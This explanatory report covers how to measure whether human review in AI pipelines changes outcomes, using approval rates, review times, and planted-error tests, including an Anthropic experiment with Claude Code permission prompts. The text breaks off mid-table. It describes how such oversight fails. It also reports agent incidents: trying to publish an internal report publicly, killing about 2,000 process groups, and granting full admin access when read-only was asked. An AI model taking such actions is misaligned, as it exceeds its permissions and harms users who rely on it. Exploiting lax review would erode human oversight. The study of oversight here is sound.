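# Measuring whether human review in AI pipelines changes outcomes

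## What a review step is, and what it means for one to change an outcome

A review step is any point in an AI pipeline where a person must check, correct, rank or approve something before it goes on. This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop". The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object that the phrase "human in the loop" has come to imply safety, while too few people examine what the oversight amounts to. Part of that examination is measuring how outcomes would have differed if nobody had checked.

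Review begins before a model exists. In data curation, people select and clean the examples that a model will learn from. For example, a doctor might delete a question and answer scraped from a health forum because the dose is wrong. Other people rank a model's draft answers by quality. Developers use these rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, whose scores guide the first model's training. Annotators who favor confident wrong answers can therefore pass that preference on to the first model.

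Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose, for instance with misleading prompts, to expose its weaknesses. Someone then triages the reports, sorting them by whether the findings are real and how severe they are, to decide what the developer acts on. A triager might read that a chatbot explained how to pick a lock and close the report as harmless. Before release, a manager or a committee reads the test results and decides whether to ship the model or hold it back. Once a system is in use, people approve the actions of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that helps keep a company's live computer systems running. It recommends actions, and engineers carry them out.

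### With the step and without it

The marginal contribution of a review step is H₀ − H₁, where H₀ is the harm that occurs without the step and H₁ is the harm that occurs with it, with everything else unchanged. It can be negative. Nobody can observe both quantities for the same item, since a reviewer either saw it or did not, so any estimate has to compare groups of items.

What "without it" means depends on the kind of review step. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two causal positions that a person can occupy. An approval requirement is a gate, where no output takes effect until the person signs, and a veto window is a switch, where the output goes ahead unless the person steps in. On the paper's definitions, a mandatory sign-off is causally necessary for every output. That is a weak property, because it holds even for a clerk who approves everything. The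 useful comparison for a gate is with a pipeline where items go through without sign-off; a comparison with a gate left shut would be uninformative. For a switch, Baum and Laux point out that watching without intervening makes no causal difference to that output, although the person would have resisted a defective one. A switch therefore makes its marginal contribution on the items where somebody uses it. A step of either kind is a ritual review if people carry it out even though removing it would leave outcomes the same.

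Marginal contribution is easy to confuse with whether the AI outperforms the human or whether it helps the human, both of which researchers also measure. Suppose an AI system alone reads 90 of 100 X-rays correctly, a radiologist alone reads 85 correctly, and the radiologist reviewing the system's readings gets 88 right. The AI outperforms the radiologist and also helps the radiologist improve, but the review makes the outcome worse, because the hospital would have had 90 correct readings without it. A study that reported only the rise from 85 to 88 would be accurate, but it would not be evidence for keeping the review.

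The pattern in that example is plausible. The AI company TinyFish summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which humans and AI together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. Where the model did better alone, adding the human lowered performance, and that part of the result concerns the human's marginal contribution.

Raw comparisons from the field can mislead in the other direction, by overstating the effect of review. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, the fraud detection system used by Michigan's unemployment agency. MIDAS flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never opened, charged those who did not answer, and began to take their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong, against 44% of those with a human reviewer. Review may not explain the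 49-point gap, because cases were not assigned to reviewers at random, and the ones they looked at may have had stronger evidence of fraud to begin with.

### From a faulty item to a prevented defect

A reviewer prevents a defect only if the item is faulty, the reviewer notices the fault, somebody acts on the reviewer's objection, and the resulting change works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
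| N | items that pass through review | 10,000 |
| p | prevalence: the share of items that are faulty | 1% |
| d | catch rate: the chance that the reviewer spots a faulty item | 0.4 |
| a | the chance that somebody acts on a catch | 0.8 |
| f | the chance that the resulting change works | 0.9 |
| w | the chance of a false alarm: the reviewer rejects or spoils a sound item | 0.5% |

Each of d, a and f is conditional on the link before it, so they multiply:

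defects prevented = N · p · d · a · f

sound items damaged = N · (1 − p) · w

In the example, 100 of the 10,000 items are faulty. The reviewer spots 40 of them, somebody acts on 32, and about 29 end up repaired. The reviewer also damages 0.5% of the 9,900 sound items, which is about 50. The review therefore changes the outcome for nearly 80 items, but it leaves the pipeline with about 21 more bad items than if there had been no review.

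Whether that is a net harm depends on how serious each kind of error is. Ignoring wages, the review's benefits equal its harms if a missed defect is about 1.7 times as harmful as a damaged sound item. If the defects are wrong drug doses and the damage is clumsy rewording, the review is well worth having.

The prevalence of defects matters as much as the reviewer's skill. With the same reviewer and a prevalence of 5%, the review prevents 144 defects and damages about 48 sound items. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the review does more harm than good once prevalence falls below roughly 1.7%. So a review that helped when the AI was poor can become harmful as the AI improves, even if the reviewer performs exactly as before.

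The formula counts defects that this step stops, including some that would have been stopped anyway. If an automatic test later in the pipeline catches half of the same errors, the step's marginal contribution falls from 29 prevented defects to 14 or 15. This kind of overlap may be common in software. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. They found that some developers, because agent-written code is hard to read, treat passed tests as a guarantee that it is correct. A reviewer who only checks that the tests passed catches no defects beyond those the tests already catch.

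### What a reviewer needs in order to be effective

Several general frameworks list the conditions for effective oversight, and these conditions match the links of the chain fairly well. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four. The first is epistemic access, meaning the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and what would avert it. Without it, d is low. The second is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, which governs a and f. The third is self-control, which a job can undermine by being so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, and the fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. The paper also warns of "pseudo-options", where the person only seems to have influence, for example because the stop button does not work or the organisation ignores the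 overseer by default. In these cases a or f is zero, so the review cannot change the outcome however good the overseer is at spotting errors.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring requires that the relevant information reach the overseer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervening requires authority, skill, willingness, and an action that is available at the time and addresses the risk. The paper judges oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe, which is close to marginal contribution. In its most demanding form, oversight must also limit the risks that human intervention itself introduces, which correspond to w in the example.

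A reviewer can meet all these conditions and still contribute little if faults are rare or another check finds the same ones. The conditions help identify where a review step fails, but they do not measure how much it changes outcomes.

The same gap appears in law. Article 14 of the AI Act requires overseers who understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output) and can override or stop the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of testing this. An auditor with a checklist checks whether there is a stop button and whether somebody has told the overseer about automation bias. An empirical test records whether overseers detect faulty outputs and override them correctly over a set period of work. The checklist is inexpensive to run,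 but a review step that does nothing can pass it. The empirical test needs people trained in running such studies, and its results may not hold in a new setting or after the system is updated. It still provides much better evidence, because it yields estimates of d and w. To estimate marginal contribution, the auditor must also find out what happens to an item after the reviewer objects.

### Effects on the people upstream

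Review can also change prevalence, which we have so far treated as fixed, because the people who produce the items know that a review is coming. If they take more care, the review has a deterrence effect, and that part of its benefit doesn't appear in any reviewer's log because nobody made the errors. They may instead take less care because they expect someone else to catch what they miss.

Both effects belong to the marginal contribution. Keeping everything else in place means that no other step comes or goes, while the people at those steps remain free to respond. Let p₁ be the prevalence with the review and p₀ the prevalence without it. Then:

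defects avoided = N · (p₀ − p₁) + N · p₁ · d · a · f

The first term is the indirect effect and the second is the chain described earlier. In the worked example, p₁ is 1%, and about 71 of the 100 faulty items get past the reviewer. If p₀ were 1.5% because people would be careless without a review, then 150 faulty items would reach users without it, and the review prevents about 79 of these, most of them by deterrence. If instead the review has made people lazy and p₀ would be 0.7%, only 70 faulty items would reach users without it. In that case users are no better off with the review, even though the reviewers stop about 29 faulty items.

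The case for either effect rests more on reasoning than on data. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) argues that a person who would bear the consequences of a system's mistakes has an incentive to minimise them. That is a reason to expect care from the person who answers for the result, but from people at earlier stages only if they would also be blamed. Gaube and colleagues, by contrast, applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers and saw a risk of diffusion of responsibility, in which each can leave the job to the other. They found this risk by documenting the overseers' assigned duties, without observing anyone at work.

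### Reasons for review other than better outcomes

A review step may serve a purpose that an error count does not measure. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for a human in the loop, only one of which includes correcting errors. A person may be there to take over in an emergency, to give reasons for a decision, to protect the dignity of those it affects or to carry responsibility. The person may also be there to slow the process down, as when a regulator requires human approval of high-speed trades. Some people are kept in the loop to preserve their jobs, and others to show that someone has taken action.

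An explanation can serve both legitimacy and appeal, since someone who is told why they were refused parole can decide whether to accept the refusal or how to contest it. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although where the data came from mattered far more. A human can therefore make a decision look more legitimate without improving it, which is worrying if the explanation is an afterthought.

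Accountability is harder to separate from outcomes, because a review that exists for accountability still needs a reviewer who could have changed the result. An organisation can name a reviewer who has no real influence and let that person absorb the blame, which Crootof and colleagues discuss under the name "liability sponge". According to Sterz and colleagues, such a person is not morally responsible, since responsibility requires causal power. People in that position seem to notice their lack of influence. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

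Learning does improve outcomes, but only later. Gaube and colleagues describe a layer of systemic oversight in which developers follow a system's behaviour over many cases and retrain or redesign it. A measurement that compares this week's items with and without review will miss that benefit.

Every review step should still be measured. A right of appeal fails if applicants cannot reach the reviewer, and a step that its owners defend as error correction should correct errors.

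### How much review goes unmeasured

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, and 86 of the survey responses were about agents in production or pilot use. In 68% of the systems, the agent ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% relied on people to check outputs.

The second figure, 74%, is based on 31 answers, so it represents about 23 systems. Respondents selected the methods that "give you confidence" in the quality of the output, so the figure measures what reassures the builders. The manual options included expert review, checking citations by hand, crowdsourced ratings and red-teaming. Many respondents came through the researchers' own networks and events, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence.

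TinyFish, writing about a survey of 86 deployed systems with the same 74% figure, states that none of them compared results with and without the review step. Pan and colleagues do not report this, and their questionnaire did not ask about it. They asked whether respondents had compared the agent with a non-agentic alternative, such as older software or human staff. Some 39% had, and 26% said that no meaningful alternative existed. The number of organisations that have measured what their reviewers add is therefore unknown, though it would be surprising if many had, since most had not compared the whole agent with an alternative.

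Some teams may already have the means to measure whether review changes outcomes. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams used no formal benchmarks and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions of a system.

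## What approval rates, override rates and review times can show

Review software usually records who decided what and when, so an organisation can compute approval rates and review times without running a study. These figures can sometimes prove that a review step does nothing, but not that it works, because a log of decisions does not record which items were faulty.

### Approval rates

Suppose a coding agent asks for permission 1,000 times and 5 of the requests are dangerous. Two reviewers each check all 1,000 requests and reject 30.

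| | Dangerous requests rejected | Safe requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 5 of 5 | 25 of 995 | 97% |
| Reviewer B | 0 of 5 | 30 of 995 | 97% |

Reviewer A prevents all of the harm and Reviewer B prevents none, yet their approval rates are identical. In terms of prevalence p, catch rate d and false-alarm rate w:

share rejected = p · d + (1 − p) · w

The log gives only the left side of the equation, so even if the prevalence is known, two unknowns remain: the catch rate, d, and the rate of objections to sound items, w. When faults are this rare, the catch rate also hardly affects the total. Between A and B, a rise in w from 2.5% to 3% offsets a drop in d from 100% to 0. The approval rate therefore mostly measures how often a reviewer objects to sound items. A high rate isn't a sign of carelessness either, because a flawless reviewer would approve 99.5% of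 these requests, while someone who never read them would approve 100%.

The approval rate limits how high the catch rate can be, because reviewers cannot stop more faulty items than they reject. The catch rate is at most the share of items rejected divided by the share that are faulty. If an independent check of a sample finds that 10% of items are faulty, and reviewers reject 3%, they miss at least 70% of the faulty items. This limit doesn't narrow the possible catch rates for A and B, because they reject six times as many requests as there are dangerous ones.

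### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask users before running commands or modifying files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post from March 2026, reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an Anthropic post from August 2026, reports 97%. Both posts present an automated check that replaces the prompts, so the company had a reason to make manual approval look bad. The increase is hard to interpret because users may have become less attentive, the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

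Anthropic takes the 97% to suggest that many users click through reflexively, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, attentive users would approve nearly all of them too. The August post also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval.

Comparing the rejection rates for plans and commands is more informative than looking at either rate alone because it rules out some explanations. Users reject plans 13 times as often as commands, which they would not do if they simply trusted the agent or never bothered to object to anything. The low rejection rate for commands must therefore have something to do with the commands, the prompts or the people who see them. Commands may deserve rejection less often, since a user can turn down a sound plan because another approach seems better, while few people care how an agent lists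 the files in a folder. Users may also read plans but skip over commands, which can come up dozens or hundreds of times a day. Or people who ask for plans may be more careful to begin with. Separating these explanations requires showing people commands that are known to be dangerous, as Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers in a separate experiment.

Users' settings are firmer evidence because they show which commands run without review. An allow rule lets every command that fits a pattern run without a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for Bash, the program that executes typed commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command at all. Another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice is just as permissive, since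 a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. These figures add up to 48%, which suggests that they are shares of all active users. If so, nearly everyone who has written a Bash rule has written one that allows almost anything. 62% of users have either run Claude Code with prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash, and 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts off.

The approval step has no effect on commands that run without a prompt, and the approval rate doesn't count them. Reports of an approval rate should therefore also give the share of actions that reached a reviewer. If users see prompts for only half of the dangerous commands, approval can prevent at most half of the harm, however attentive they are.

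Users who have stopped approving each action may still be watching the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers a study by Anthropic in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. That share rose with experience, and so did interventions, though The Decoder describes the increase in interventions as small. Because these users oversee the agent by interrupting it rather than by approving actions beforehand, the measures that matter are how often they interrupt and on which actions.

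### Override rates in public-sector risk scoring

For AI systems that recommend decisions, the usual statistic is the override rate. Published rates for government risk scoring range from about 5% to 39%, and most of these figures are old.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and the system assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection she gets. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), citing a 2014 study, reports that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. Officials still gave a figure of about 95% in a New York Times investigation, which The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Officers can raise a score but not lower it, so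 the 95% includes an unknown number of cases in which an officer thought the score was too high.

The algorithm auditor Eticas concludes from the 95% that officers are delegating their judgement to the system. The rate alone does not support this, partly because officers supply the answers from which VioGén computes the score. An officer who believes a woman is in danger can let that belief influence the questionnaire. Something similar happened in Polish job centres, which used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups between 2014 and 2019. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that many clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, but others adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected, which an override count would miss.

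The Star reports that VioGén had assessed 98 women whose killings were later examined in a judicial review, and had scored 55 of them as negligible or low risk. Officers' review did not prevent those 55 deaths, but the figure does not show how many of the women an attentive officer could have recognised as being in danger.

Prisons in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend, and about 100 staff validate its ratings. Eleven years after the system was introduced, validators reached the same result as the algorithm in at least 95% of cases, according to an official cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. An official report from 2014 found that RisCanvi had rated only 57% of the inmates who did not reoffend as low risk and the other 43% higher. Validators who change at most 5% of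 all ratings can have corrected only a small part of those higher ratings. They were not necessarily careless, since nobody can foresee exactly who will reoffend. The prison service has also updated the tool since 2014.

The highest override rate comes from the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A screening tool scores each report from 1 to 20, and the highest-scoring reports are investigated unless staff override that default. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) found that staff followed 61% of these defaults between December 2016 and November 2018 and overrode the other 39%. The department's review of the research (2024) cites an earlier study that put the override rate at about a quarter. It says that supervisors still override defaults "regularly" but gives no current rate. Allegheny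 County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool, which is still in use, as a support for professional judgement.

Allegheny's override rate of 39% shows that staff were not simply passing on the computer's recommendation. It cannot be compared with the Spanish rate of 5%, because it covers only the reports with the highest scores, while the Spanish rate covers all cases. It also does not show whether the overrides were correct, which researchers have had to test by other means. In the tool's first year, a technical fault caused some wrong scores to appear on staff's screens. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. This is better evidence that staff used their own judgement, because they must have been drawing on other information about the families.

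### Review times

Review time is decisive evidence when it is too short for the reviewer to have read the item. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported such a case at the American health insurer Cigna. A computer program checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the diagnosis, and marked mismatches for denial. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna's doctors signed the denials, in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took about ten seconds. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

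Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but an average could conceal a few careful reviews among many instant ones. The average still limits how many there can have been:

share of items read properly ≤ average time ÷ time needed to read one

A follow-up article republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, reports that Cigna's own dashboards allowed four minutes for a prior authorisation, a decision on whether to cover an expensive treatment in advance. If a denial needs that long, the doctors can have read at most one file in 200. Four minutes may be more than a claim of a few hundred dollars needs, although one doctor recalled colleagues protesting that it was too short even for prior authorisations. If a denial needs only 30 seconds, the doctors can still have read at most 4% of the files.

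The doctors' signatures can therefore have changed very few outcomes. Cigna had the figures to see this, since it sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many such cases they had handled. Review times don't show whether the denials were justified. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge let part of a class action over the system proceed. The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

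A review can be both quick and careful if the item is short or the reviewer did the reading earlier. A developer needs only about a second to read a command that lists a folder's contents, and may have been following the agent's work before the approval prompt appeared. An organisation therefore needs a benchmark suited to each kind of item, which it can set by timing a few people it has asked to read carefully.

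Long review times prove even less, because they can include time the reviewer spent on something else. A developer who only checks that the tests passed could spend five minutes on the results without reading the code. A reviewer may also read a request without understanding it, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites earlier research on permission prompts to support this point.

### Edits, differences between reviewers, and drift

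Where reviewers can rewrite an item, the log may show how much they changed. If a reviewer changes nothing, the review had no direct effect on the text, although the people who wrote it may have taken more care because they expected it to be reviewed. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its value. Correcting a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg removes one character and could save a life, while a reviewer may rephrase every sentence and still miss the wrong dose. Sorting a sample of edits by hand into corrections and matters of taste is more informative than counting characters.

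Differences between reviewers show whether an outcome depends on who reviews the item. Suppose items reach reviewers at random and, over many items, one reviewer rejects 2% and another 10%. The items cannot explain the gap, so at least one reviewer is changing outcomes. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior call screeners in Allegheny County persistently sent more reports on for investigation than their junior colleagues did. If both groups handled similar calls, the screeners were not all just following the algorithm's score. The difference does not show whether the senior screeners found more abuse or put more families through needless investigations.

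When the spread in rejection rates is small, reviewers may still disagree on individual requests. Reviewers A and B have the same rejection rate but disagree on every dangerous request, which only an item-by-item comparison of their decisions would reveal. Changes in consistency are also hard to detect in small teams. The 2019 evaluation in Allegheny had only 11 screeners with enough calls both before and after the tool was introduced, so it could probably have detected only very large changes.

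Drift is a change in a reviewer's decisions over a shift or session. If approvals rise towards the end, the reviewer may be tired, or the later items may have been easier. Analysts can tell which from the log only if items arrive in an order unrelated to their difficulty. Inattention is a plausible cause. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings over time, and Eticas cites a 2020 report that Spanish officers relied more on VioGén's scores when the pandemic increased their workload. A steady approval rate doesn't rule out drift, because someone who reviews like A in the morning and like B in the afternoon would still approve 97% all day.

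### What to record

Better tests need more than a count of clicks. For every item, or for a random sample if that costs too much, an organisation should record:

- The AI's proposal, exactly as it stood before review. This is what would have gone ahead without the reviewer.
- The reviewer's first view, written down before the AI's proposal appears. Without it, nobody can tell agreement from deference.
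- The final decision, including any edits and whether somebody carried it out.
- The reason, in a few words, so that a corrected error does not look the same as a change of style.
- The later outcome, preferably judged by someone who has not seen the AI's proposal. Allegheny's investigators never see the score, for example. Outcomes are often missing for one side of the decision, which is the problem of selective labels: a command that a reviewer blocked never gets the chance to do damage. Complaints are a weak substitute. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so most wrongful denials would have left no trace in its records.

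## Planting known errors to see how many reviewers catch

An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate, which its logs don't show, by planting known errors among the ordinary items. The reviewers work as usual, and the organisation counts how many of the planted errors they catch. If a clinic adds 100 notes with a wrong dose to the queue and its reviewers correct 60, their catch rate for that kind of error is about 60%. Adding some items known to be sound gives the false-alarm rate as well. The organisation can then use both rates to estimate the marginal contribution of review.

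### False guns in airport baggage

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for decades. Orrd (2000), in *Is that a gun or just a security test?*, reported that the US aviation regulator was about to show screeners fake images of guns and explosives. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

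Threat image projection software draws a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without it. Airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). European Union rules prescribe extra training for screeners whose scores on these images fall below a threshold, and American screeners can face the same if they miss a monthly target. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) describes that target as too sensitive to publish.

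Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many a screener must see before the score means much. About 100 were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners and the rest is luck. Reliability then grew as a standard formula predicts, where r is the present reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes:

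new reliability = k · r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) · r)

Reaching a reliability of 0.9, which Buser and colleagues consider ideal when a score affects someone's job, would take nearly 400 projected threats. At this airport, where 2.9% of bags carried one, a screener needed to inspect about 3,400 bags to see even 100.

Screeners who detected more projected threats also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that planted errors can identify the stronger reviewers, but weaker evidence about how many real threats those reviewers catch. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one airport detected 88% of projected threats, whereas *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss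 rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap, but detecting 88% of projected threats does not guarantee a similar rate for real weapons.

### Why people miss rare faults

Airports had another reason to project false threats. Real threats are extremely rare, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. The miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

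Experts also miss more when targets are rare, even in their own jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to a radiologist who expected to find some. The clinic and the laboratory also differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Lack of effort seems an unlikely explanation, though, since doctors have more reason to try hard when they believe the patients are real.

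Rarity seems to affect people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to see it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say that one was present, but their ability to distinguish targets from other things did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average shift is probably somewhat inflated. Greater reluctance to report a target should also reduce false alarms. In the mammography study, the false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

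A reviewer's catch rate therefore depends on how common defects are. As an AI system improves and its defects become rarer, reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of them, so the number they prevent will fall faster than the total.

The same effect can distort the test, because planting errors makes errors more common. If 0.3% of items are faulty and an organisation plants enough errors to raise the share to 5%, it learns how its reviewers perform at 5%. Radiologists found 88% of cancers in the laboratory session but 70% in the clinic, so a hospital that had tested them only in the laboratory would have overestimated how many cancers they find in practice.

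Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues measured how planting targets changes performance on ordinary items (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026). Students searched screens full of letters for two rare targets, a T and an O. In one experiment, the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens with a target, 80% of which showed the same letter. The students' catch rate for that letter on the ordinary screens rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. In another experiment, all the planted targets were the same letter, and the students became no better at finding the other one.

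Planted errors make reviewers more alert to errors of the same kind, which raises their score, but may not help them catch other kinds. This matters most for very rare faults. In a search game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers could therefore score well on common planted errors and still miss most instances of the rare fault an organisation fears most.

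### Designing the test

The planted errors should be based on real incidents. Anthropic describes three from its own use of Claude Code that would make good templates. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs. In the third, a user wanted read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. A test could ask reviewers to approve each command in its original setting, with different file names.

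Planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected threats, and 34% of the fakes were flawed. Some guns seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others lay on top of a small purse, an implausible place to hide one. The problem affected 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in trays, but only 8% of those projected onto bags. Reviewers who learn to recognise the fakes can score well and still miss real faults.

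Planting errors less often keeps the error rate closer to normal but makes the test take longer. Evans and colleagues took nine months to plant 50 cancers, which raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. A team that plants one error per 100 items must review 10,000 items to encounter 100 planted errors. If that takes too long, spreading the test over more reviewers is better than planting errors more often.

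Reviewers must not know which items are planted or, if possible, which behaviour the test measures, but they can know that tests take place. The radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, and none reported recognising a planted scan. Telling reviewers during the test whether they were right changes what the test is meant to measure. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback on every item enlarges the low-prevalence effect, presumably because it keeps confirming that nothing was there, whereas Becker and colleagues recommend feedback on planted items because it makes targets seem more common. An organisation that wants a measurement should therefore save the feedback for the end.

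A planted error must not cause harm, whether the reviewer approves or rejects it. An approved error must not take effect, and a rejection should not lead anyone to start treating a patient who does not exist. Evans and colleagues gave the scans invented names and numbers, and they told radiologists that a scan was planted as soon as they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. For training data, somebody has to keep a list of the planted examples and remove them all before training begins.

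Scoring requires sound items as well as faulty ones, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. Projecting threats onto passengers' bags measures only catches. Buser and colleagues point out that airports can also measure false alarms if they insert complete images of bags, some of them harmless. False alarms matter because a reviewer who notices more errors than usual may start rejecting more items. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of frequent targets raised both catches and false alarms. Reviewers should also say what is wrong with an item, as the radiologists did by marking the location of each lesion. Otherwise, someone who rejects a dangerous command because of its formatting gets credit for catching the danger.

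The result needs an interval, because small tests are very imprecise. If reviewers catch k of n planted errors, a common 95% interval (Wilson's) is:

(k + 1.92) ÷ (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 ÷ (n + 3.84) × √(k(n − k) ÷ n + 0.96)

A team that catches 10 of 20 planted errors probably has a true catch rate between 30% and 70%. If it catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%. These ranges assume that the results are independent. If three reviewers each see 30 errors, one careless reviewer can lower a third of the results, and the true uncertainty is larger. Giving each reviewer only one error avoids this.

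### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic used this method in an experiment it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

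Of the 1,053 testers, 143 rejected the command, a catch rate of 13.6% (interval 11.6% to 15.8%). More than four in five approved it, although Anthropic had chosen it for being obviously dangerous. Unlike the 97% approval rate, this result is incompatible with careful reading, at least for these testers.

The catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, and so could the low-prevalence effect, because someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has little reason to expect a harmful one. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly all along.

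It is hard to say how well the 13.6% catch rate applies to ordinary users. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment cannot distinguish good reviewers from lucky ones or compare how well the same person spots different kinds of danger. Anthropic's plan to replace the prompts is another reason for caution. Ordinary users still seem unlikely to catch most dangerous commands, but a true rate of 5% or 30% would not be surprising.

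### What the tester adds to the classifier

Anthropic ran the same commands through the automated check, a classifier that blocks actions it classifies as risky. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. Because the commands were the same, the testers' decisions can be paired with the classifier's. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and both allowed 110.

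| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
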